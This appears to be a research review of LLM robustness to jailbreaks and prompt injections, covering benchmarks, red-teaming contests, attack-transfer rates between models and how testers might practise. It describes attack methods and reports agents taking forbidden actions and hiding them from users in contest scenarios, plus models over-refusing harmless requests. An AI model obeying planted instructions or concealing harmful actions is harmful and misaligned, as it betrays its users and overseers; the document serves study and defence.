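The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, performed on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of what the article calls "very strong" attacks. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

The simple formula for repeated attempts gives a success rate of 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate. For a hundred attempts it gives 99%, but the attacks still failed in more than a third of the scenarios. As in Sol's case, the scenarios must differ in difficulty.

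A crude alternative fits all three numbers. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and that 7.5% of attempts succeed in each of the others. The average success rate for a single attempt across all scenarios is then 4.7%.

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios equally hard | 37% never fall, the rest fall to 7.5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
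| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The good fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable, since they could just be very hard. A beta distribution can also match the first and last measurements, though it gives only 28% at ten attempts. At a thousand attempts, the crude model still predicts 63%, while the beta distribution predicts about 84%. Finding out what a thousand attempts would achieve requires making them, or at least many more than a hundred.

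Two models with identical scores after one attempt can have very different scores after a hundred. A tester comparing a stand-in with a frontier model should therefore use the same number of attempts on both, and preferably publish results for several numbers of attempts, as Gray Swan did for Opus 4.5.

### Newer models are usually harder, with exceptions

Several comparisons point to a broad improvement in robustness. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's aiXamine platform has run the same tests on 121 models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) score jailbreak robustness out of 100. Claude's score rose from 70.5 for version 3.5 to 98.5 for version 4.5, OpenAI's from 51.4 for GPT-4o to 90.2 for GPT-5, and Grok's from 47.4 for version 3 to 73.2 for version 4.

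Injection results have improved as well. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) summarises figures that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, with the same 1,130 attacks used on both models. The drop from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts, less than a year earlier, may be partly due to the attacks, since Gray Swan used a different set for that model.

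An older hosted model can still be a hard practice target. Timm and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came just before Fable 5 and Sol, and found no universal jailbreaks on either. They attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester who wants to practise on a model that is easier to break would have to use an even older one, or one from another developer.

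Results for the two versions of Grok in FAR.AI's test were more mixed. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. The developer may have concentrated on biology, but the results alone can't establish that.

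The clearest apparent drop in robustness is in Anthropic's Fable line. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. All three models faced two types of attack. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and uses the target's responses to decide which to develop and which to drop. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for instance with an appeal to authority, without first seeing a response from the target. Franco counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

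| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that drew some answer, tree search worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came largely from its empty responses. But an attacker gets nothing from an empty response, so the overall rates are more useful in practice. The rates for answered prompts also compare different sets of prompts, since the models did not all answer the same ones.

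Fable 5.1 looks much worse than Fable 5 at resisting persuasion, with attacks succeeding 18 times as often. However, Franco changed the attacker between the two tests, from one safety-removed Qwen model to a newer one. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both kinds of attack to a similar degree, yet success with tree search rose by a factor of only 1.7. But a better writer might well help persuasion more, because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, whereas tree search can recover from a poor start. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so. Fable 5.1 is probably weaker than Fable 5 against persuasion, though how much weaker is uncertain.

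It also improved in the important area of child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A stronger attacker is unlikely to explain that drop. The weak points of the three models barely overlap. Franco's attacks did best on phishing and ransomware requests against Opus 4.8 (26.7%), on misinformation against Fable 5 (21.7%) and on psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1 (45.6%). None of the phishing and ransomware attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1. A tester who rehearsed malware requests on Opus 4.8 would have got entirely the wrong idea of how Fable 5.1 would respond.

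Franco confirmed 620 harmful responses from Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on the same model. These results are compatible because FAR.AI needed a single attack that worked on three-quarters of a domain's requests, whereas Franco's attacker wrote a new prompt for each request and needed it to work only once. Most of Franco's ten categories also lie outside the weapons and cyber domains that FAR.AI tested. When Franco tried fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates on Fable 5, only 17 of 46,956 attempts succeeded, which is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a reliable static attack.

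### Why a small open-weight model can outscore Claude

On aiXamine's jailbreak tests, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 98.8 and Claude 4.5 scored 98.5. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did better, at 99.5. Taken at face value, these scores would make a free model on a laptop as hard a practice target as one of the leading hosted models of late 2025. They are hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's results, in which attackers succeeded nearly always against one open-weight model and almost two-thirds of the time against another.

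Scores this close to 100 leave no room to tell strong models apart, so a difference of 0.3 points is effectively a tie. A harder test might show a wide gap between the two models, in favour of either one.

The tests also measure different things. Deniz and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks, and Gray Swan's benchmark tested it for indirect injections. An injection may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, so training a model to recognise dangerous requests may not help. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, but in Anthropic's comparison, injections succeeded within 15 attempts more than three times as often against Sol as against Opus 4.8.

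The results also come from different open-weight models. Nemotron and Kimi had the high injection rates, and Qwen had the high aiXamine scores. Open-weight models vary widely even within aiXamine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 91.9 for jailbreak robustness, while Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored 47.8, about the same as the closed Grok 3. So Qwen3.5 could be robust against jailbreaks while other open-weight models are not.

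Another likely reason is that developers already know the tests. One of aiXamine's three jailbreak tests takes its requests from AdvBench, a collection public since 2023, and another hides requests in well-known encodings and ciphers. Developers have had years to train against both. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact versions.

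Qwen's other results make it more plausible that it was trained on the kinds of jailbreak in the test. On aiXamine's safety-alignment tests, which include plainly harmful requests, the nine-billion-parameter model scored only 86.6, compared with 97.0 for Claude 4.5. All the larger Qwen3.5 models show the same pattern, with jailbreak scores near 99 and alignment scores around 85. It would be odd for a model to resist disguised requests better than undisguised ones unless its training had covered those disguises. The two sets of tests use different requests and graders, so this is a strong hint at most.

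The difference between static and adaptive attacks explains less than one might expect, because adaptive tests themselves vary in difficulty. The third aiXamine jailbreak test uses PAIR, a method in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. A model's jailbreak score is the average of the three tests, so the smaller Qwen must have scored at least 96.4 on PAIR, even if it was perfect on the other two. By the same arithmetic, Claude 4.5 failed at most 4.5% of aiXamine's PAIR test. Franco's version of PAIR succeeded in 7.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8, a newer model. The two evaluations used different requests and settings, and perhaps attackers of different strength.

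Caution can also raise a model's jailbreak robustness score. Among the models in aiXamine, those that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39 between jailbreak robustness and willingness to answer harmless prompts). Qwen3.5-9B and Claude 4.5 both refused harmless requests more often than models such as Grok 3. A model that refuses anything odd-looking will do well against old jailbreak templates, which tend to look odd, but it may do much worse against plausible requests in ordinary language, such as those that worked on Fable 5.1.

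The way responses are judged can change the ranking of models with similar scores. In Franco's panel, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the suspected jailbreaks it reviewed, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. If one or two votes out of five had been enough to confirm a jailbreak, Opus 4.8 would have ranked as the least robust of the three models, instead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5 ranked as the most robust under every voting rule. Deniz and colleagues scored their whole suite with two judges and found nearly perfect agreement, so grading probably doesn't explain why Qwen scored level with Claude. It also couldn't easily explain the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

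Attack type and familiar prompts are therefore the most likely explanations. Running Qwen3.5-9B against FAR.AI's rewritten combinations and Gray Swan's private injections would test both. Deniz and colleagues also found that a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test were 47 points apart on average, which is a problem for anyone relying on a single jailbreak score. A tester whose old template fails on Qwen has learned only that Qwen resists that template, and should try a different kind of attack before deciding that the model is hard to break.

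## What human attackers achieve against different models

Standardised tests mostly use attacks written or programmed beforehand, whereas a person can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something else. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues for competitions on these grounds, since real attackers also adapt their methods to the target. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while static attacks succeeded in none.

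The best comparisons of how different models hold up against human attackers come from two competitions that Gray Swan held in 2025. Both show that some models take many times more effort to break than others. They provide much less evidence about how people get good at breaking them.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, each set up as an agent with simulated tools and a set of rules. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to get it to reveal someone else's record. In another, it sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers 44 behaviours that participants tried to elicit, which Gray Swan released in four weekly waves.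 Automated judges scored the attempts, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute handled appeals.

Participants saw code names instead of model names. The secrecy rule, listed on Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* page, was the same as the Proving Ground's and should have limited copying. The $171,800 prize pool included $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed.

Gray Swan (2025) published totals for every model, although seven remain anonymous at their developers' request. These are ten of the others:

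| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2,259 | 2.44% | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% | 39 |
| Command R | 103,121 | 3,833 | 3.72% | 27 |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% | 24 |
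| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 15 |

The last column is probably the most useful for someone planning a test. Someone moving from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet could expect to need four or five times as many attempts for each success. The main leaderboard counted distinct breaks, so participants had little reason to repeat one. The column should therefore be a fair guide to how many attempts a first success takes, though it includes attempts by people who never got one.

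Five participants tied for first place with 924 breaks each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every behaviour on every model that counted towards the ranking. The best attackers took longer to break robust models, but still broke them.

How an attack reached the model mattered about as much as which model it targeted. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was wider when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action (36.8% against 4.2%). Someone who has only practised typing attacks into a chat window may underestimate how easily instructions planted in a document can compromise the same agent.

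### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, tested only indirect injections. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. The results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four others from a pilot wave. Some of the agents used tools such as email, some wrote code and others operated a computer through its screen.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

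Some of that 17-fold gap comes from the second check. Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of harmful actions that passed both checks. Dividing the overall success rate by that share gives a rough estimate of how often the agent took a harmful action at all.

| Model | Overall success rate | Harmful actions that also passed the second check | Harmful action taken (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
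| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2.1% |

Counting only harmful actions, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus. The differences within the Claude family shrink even more, from a factor of 2.6 between Haiku and Opus to about 1.5. Opus was somewhat less likely to do what the attacker wanted, and much more likely to reveal it when it did. The last column is the relevant one for a tester who only cares whether the money leaves the account.

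Success rates also varied by setting, from 4.82% against tool-using agents to 3.13% against agents operating a computer and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the material in the models' safety training. Gemini and Opus, however, were more vulnerable when operating a computer than when using tools. The rates were 16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini, and 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus.

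Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau, as Dziemian (2026) stresses in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. More effort would presumably have broken some of the 24 scenarios in which Opus resisted every attack.

All of these rates are higher than a real attacker should expect. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action they had to trigger and with what arguments. Someone sending a malicious email to a stranger's assistant would have to guess most of this. Gray Swan also asked providers to switch off any filters that normally sit in front of the model.

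Willison (2026) discusses a smaller public challenge in which an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 had a secret to protect and a short list of rules against obeying emails. All 6,000 attempts failed. At the rate participants achieved against Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 would have succeeded. The newer model may be more robust, but the single target and the added rules could also explain the result. The failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05% if the attempts were independent, but they surely weren't, since people repeat themselves and each other. Willison also warns against treating the failures as a guarantee.

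Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company has also run a three-week bounty for injections against production agents, including the software around the model. The 2025 rates therefore show how 2025 models compared and are a poor basis for choosing a model now.

### How comparable the models are

Strong attackers can skew a comparison of models in an open contest if they mostly choose the same few models. In the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of made-up model names, so nobody could seek out or avoid Claude because of its reputation. The menu listed these names alphabetically and selected the first by default, so people who never changed the selection attacked an effectively random model.

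This seems to have worked as far as the number of attackers goes. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often attacks on it succeeded.

Two models attacked by the same number of people may still have faced attackers of different skill. Participants could switch models whenever they liked, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Suppose two models are equally robust, and an expert succeeds in 10% of attempts on either while everyone else succeeds in 1%. If the expert makes half of the attempts on the first model and a tenth of those on the second, attacks will succeed 5.5% of the time on the first and 1.9% on the second. A gap of that size between two models in the Arena could, in principle, come entirely from who attacked them.

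Letting people choose which model to attack also affected how many attempts each model received. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the most robust model received more attempts than the least robust one, probably because people kept going until they had broken every model. In the Arena, the less robust Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 60% more attempts than Opus 4.5.

For the same reason, the published margins of error are too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool-using agents, which is about what you get if you treat some 90,000 attempts as independent. But a few dozen people made most of those attempts, often by varying a favourite attack. The gap between Opus and Gemini is far too large for this to matter, but the half-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is less certain.

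Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking switched off, to be fair to models that cannot think before answering, so the results may not apply to the many people who use these models with thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst, was one of the three that ran with thinking on, so a lack of thinking does not explain its result. The earlier contest is little help in predicting the effect of thinking, because the differences it found were small and went in opposite directions. Turning thinking on reduced the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61% to 1.47%, while the rate against o3-mini was slightly higher with more thinking (4.75%) than with the default amount (4.23%).

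Comparisons between models are more reliable within a contest than across contests. The two overall success rates, 3.4% and 3.2%, are close, but the tasks were different and only the Arena required concealment as a rule. The wording of the instructions may also affect success rates. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, and gave the versions to AI attackers, which made 22,500 attacks in all. Attackers succeeded more often when their instructions contained examples and less often when their instructions defined harm explicitly. People may react differently, but organisers who want to compare this year's models with last year's should probably keep the instructions the same.

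### Family and training matter more than capability

The Arena included too few models to show whether capability is related to attack success. The correlation between the two was −0.31, which is not significant, but with 13 models a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in size to be significant. The data are compatible with any true value from about −0.74 to +0.29, so capability could still matter a fair amount.

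Capability alone, though, is a poor guide to how hard a model is to break. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini (8.5% versus 4.8%). In the earlier contest, GPT-4.5 was slightly easier to break than GPT-4o, even though it was about ten times the size and did better on capability tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model in its family, was as hard to break as GPT-4o and much harder than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A tester who picks a practice target by size could easily end up with one that is harder to break than the model they are preparing for.

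The developer is a better guide to how well a model resists attack. Claude models took the first three places in the 2025 challenge, and in the Arena attacks succeeded clearly less often against the Claude and GPT families than against the rest. The ranking of families has been fairly stable. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives more of Anthropic's July results for 15 attempts. The success rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 20.8%.

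These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they may overstate how robust every lab's models are, because after the Arena Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models to train against. Gray Swan held back part of the data to protect the benchmark.

Within a family, more capable models have often been harder to break. In the Arena, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is not quite like for like because only Haiku had thinking on. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. GPT-4.5 was an exception, as was Mythos 5 in Anthropic's browser tests.

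If family matters so much, it is probably because models from one developer tend to go through similar safety training. Such training varies in effectiveness. Meta entered SecAlign-70B, a model it had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and people still broke it more often than any Claude or GPT model. However, the contests cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between developers. That would require people to attack two versions of the same model that differ only in their safety training.

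### OpenAI's test with paid attackers

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the more trusted of two conflicting instructions. For example, the developer might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and the user might then try to get it. During training, an attacker model without safeguards kept looking for messages that made GPT-5-Mini disobey, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it still followed the more trusted instruction.

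The researchers then hired 127 remote workers across the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a task type. The three systems were the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each answer for disobedience. Because the workers were assigned their targets, they had much less of the free choice that weakens the contests.

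On top of their wages, workers who succeeded at a combination split a bounty of $30 for every person assigned to it, usually $510 in total. The only worker to succeed at a hard combination therefore earned far more from it than each of ten workers who succeeded at an easy one, and anyone who shared a working attack would reduce their own payout.

| System | Tasks attacked | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
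|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After robustness training | 265 | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with output monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

There were only 19 types of task, so each "task" is apparently one person's attempt to break one type on one system. Training cut the share of tasks that attackers broke by about two-thirds, without making the model noticeably more capable. Both versions scored 83% on GPQA Diamond, and the trained one scored one point higher on a mathematics test. This is better evidence than either contest that training can change how hard a model is to break without changing its capability.

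The monitor's contribution is less certain. The percentages correspond to about 31 successes without it and 19 with it. If the monitor did nothing, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, and more often if successes cluster among a few talented workers.

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise in average attempts from 33 to 52 to people putting more effort into attacking the trained model. People presumably stop once they succeed, so a harder target would cause some of that rise even if nobody tried harder. The drop to 43 with the monitor on may mean that some workers gave up sooner.

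The trained model had also practised on the types of task that the workers attacked, which involved PINs and banned words, though it had not faced the workers themselves. The same training may not cut attackers' success by two-thirds in other settings, such as when a shopping agent reads a malicious review.

### What is known about skill

Attackers clearly differ in skill. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from one person. It is harder to say what these people know that others don't.

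Knowing a list of techniques does not seem to be enough to attack a model successfully. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%. Rates varied far more across models, from 0.5% to 8.5%. Most attempts combined several strategies, which blurs the differences between them, but the choice of strategy still looks less important than the choice of target. The best attackers may be better at adapting a familiar strategy to each case.

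The largest set of practice logs comes from Crucible, a free training site from the security company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. In a typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret string from a chatbot or trick an agent into running a command. Most of the targets ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral or Llama, so Crucible is a good example of people practising on weak models.

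Of the users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. Many of them hardly tried, since the median user made only 18 attempts. The mean was 128, and one person made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. Only about 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on.

Difficulty depends only partly on the model. Among the challenges that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, 85% of users solved the easiest and 11% solved the hardest. The true range may be wider, because beginners probably avoid challenges that look hard. A course designer can therefore make a weak model hard to attack by changing the task and the rules around it, as Microsoft does in its labs. This may not necessarily make the practice more like attacking a frontier model, because the obstacle may be a token limit or a database query and have little to do with how the model resists attacks.

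Mulla and colleagues' main finding is that automation helps. Users solved 69.5% of challenges when they scripted at least some of their attempts and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Only about 5% of user-challenge pairs involved any automation.

Automation's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. People who can write a script to attack a chatbot are likely to be better at attacking chatbots in general. The way sessions were sorted also biases the comparison towards automation, because the first step labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. Users who tried a few things and left therefore count as manual failures. Purely automated efforts succeeded more often (76.9%) than mixed ones (63.1%). This is odd if the best approach is for a human to come up with ideas and test them with a script, but people may have turned to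 a script only after getting stuck.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't bother to automate a problem they can solve in a few minutes. Either way, the case for learning to automate is stronger now that an AI attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) has outperformed human red-teamers on the Arena's scenarios.

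None of this shows that people improve with practice, because Mulla and colleagues compare methods of attack and do not follow individual users across challenges. Raw solve rates are not enough to tell either. In the site's six-part series of secret-extraction challenges, the solve rate falls from 73% on the first part to 45% on the sixth, even though the number of users drops from 394 to 122 and those who remain are presumably keener. These users may have been learning quickly, with the solve rate falling because the challenges got harder even faster.

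For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of attacks. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers also argue that practitioners tend to overlook the context in which people use a model, who those people are and what happens over a longer exchange. A large part of professional red teaming is deciding what would count as a serious failure for a particular product. Learners don't practise this on a training target with a fixed secret, because the failure is already defined.

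### How to test whether practice carries over

None of these studies trains people on a weaker model and then tests them on a stronger one. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge came close by accident, because Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end, when participants had already spent weeks on the same behaviours with other models. They succeeded in 2.50% of attempts against o3, about the same as against OpenAI's older o1 (2.56%). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the late start may have inflated o3's rate, which implies that practice on other models may have helped. But no unpractised group attacked o3 at the same time for comparison.

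A proper experiment would recruit people who have never attacked AI models and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would practise for, say, ten hours on a small open-weight model, another would spend the same time on a frontier model with the provider's permission, and the third would do ordinary security exercises for as long. Everyone would then attack the same frontier model in new scenarios, with a fixed number of attempts and an automatic check for success. OpenAI's shared bounty would keep them trying and discourage them from sharing what they learned.

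If the first group beat the third, practice on the weak model would have helped. The gap between the first and second groups would show how much people lose by practising on a stand-in. The first group could even do worse than the third if practising on an easy target led them to rely on tricks that fail against a stronger model. Weak models are usually both less capable and less robust, so a fourth group that practised on a small model with robustness training, such as the one Guo and colleagues made, would help separate the two effects. If that group did as well as the second, course designers could choose small models for their robustness without worrying about capability.

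The experiment would need more people than OpenAI hired. If unpractised attackers break 12% of tasks and practice raises this to 20%, 33 people per group doing ten tasks each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming a person's results on different tasks are unrelated. But some people are better attackers than others, so each person's results will be correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 90 people, or roughly 360 for all four groups.

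Gray Swan could get a rougher answer with less effort from its own records, since it has run the Arena repeatedly and some people must have entered more than once. Because the default model is random, it could compare newcomers who started on a weak model with those who started on a robust one, and check which group later did better against the strongest models. Many would have switched models early on, which would dilute any effect, but the starting point would at least be random.

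## Replaying attacks found on one model against another

Testing whether an attack carries over to a new model is easier than testing whether a person's skill does, because a tester can take an attack that worked on one model, run it unchanged on another and count the successes. Gray Swan did this with 2,679 attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, almost never succeeded on Opus. This suggests that attacks collected on a weaker model are unlikely to work on a frontier model, though there are exceptions.

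### How to calculate a transfer rate

The source is the model an attack was found on, and the target is the model it is then tried on. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as transferable if it produces harmful behaviour in both. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the source that also work on the target. A fair replay keeps the wording, the scenario and the test for success the same. Researchers comparing several models arrange the rates in a transfer matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target.

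The diagonal of the matrix shows how often attacks work when replayed on the model they were found on. Many fail, because a model's responses vary from run to run and some of the original successes were lucky. Suppose 1,000 attacks each work 10% of the time. About 100 succeed on the first try and go into the collection, but only about ten of those work on the second. If the tester replayed the collection on another copy of the same model, the transfer rate would be about 10%, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the two models were very different.

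Dividing by the success rate of the reruns corrects for this:

corrected transfer rate = success rate on the target ÷ success rate when rerun on the source

For example, a tester has 200 attacks that each worked once on a stand-in. When the tester runs them all again, 120 work on the stand-in and 6 work on the target. The raw transfer rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The rerun rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the corrected transfer rate is 3% ÷ 60% = 5%. Dividing the interval by 60% as well gives roughly 2.3% to 10.7%, which doesn't account for any uncertainty in the rerun rate.

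The 5% is a ratio of two averages. It does not mean that 5% of the 120 repeatable attacks transferred, because some of the six successes may have come from the 80 attacks that failed when rerun. The ratio can also exceed 100% if the target is easier to break than the source. Running every attack ten times on both models would measure transfer much more clearly, but few researchers do this. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) complain in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that evaluations typically report a single success rate and ignore stability across runs and transfer between models.

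A transfer rate also needs a baseline. In the Arena, people succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Opus 4.5, so a collection of old attacks that worked on it 3% of the time would have succeeded six times as often as a typical fresh attempt. But a high rate may owe little to the attack. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested images designed to jailbreak models that accept pictures. In one test, the open-weight LLaVA-v1.6 complied with 88% of the harmful requests with the attack image and 80% without any attack.

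### What transferred between the Arena's models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They tested the 13 models from the competition and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a non-thinking version of Kimi K2. They ran each attack once per model, using a slightly smaller set of 2,449 attacks for four models that cannot read images.

| Model the attacks first broke | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
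|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (reruns) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 0% for Qwen is rounded, so at most one of the 276 attacks worked on Opus. Correcting for reruns makes little difference here. At least half of the Qwen attacks worked again on Qwen, so the correction can at most double a rate that is below 0.4%.

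The correction matters more for the Opus attacks. Dziemian and colleagues put the rate at which attacks worked again at 50% or more, so 60% is plausible for Opus. If the rate was 60%, the corrected transfer rates would run from 73% to 135%. Rates above 100% would mean that the attacks worked more reliably on some weaker models than on Opus, the model people wrote them for.

The average success rate across all the attacks was 53% on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These averages depend heavily on which models the attacks were found on. 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while 609, less than a quarter of the total, came from the five Claude and GPT models together. The 2.5% for Opus overstates how well attacks transfer to it, because it includes attacks found on Opus itself. Those make up at least 22 of the roughly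 67 successes, so attacks found on other models worked on Opus at most about 1.7% of the time.

A tester can break a weak model with attacks found on almost any other model, but the choice of source matters most when the target is robust. On Gemini 3 Pro, attacks found on Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time, nearly three times the average for all attacks. On Qwen3 VL, they succeeded at most 81% of the time, about one and a half times the average.

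Turning thinking off also made some difference: 35% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 without thinking, compared with 30% with it. The true gap may be wider, because the collection included 211 attacks found on the thinking version and none found on the non-thinking version.

### Do strong attacks exploit shared flaws?

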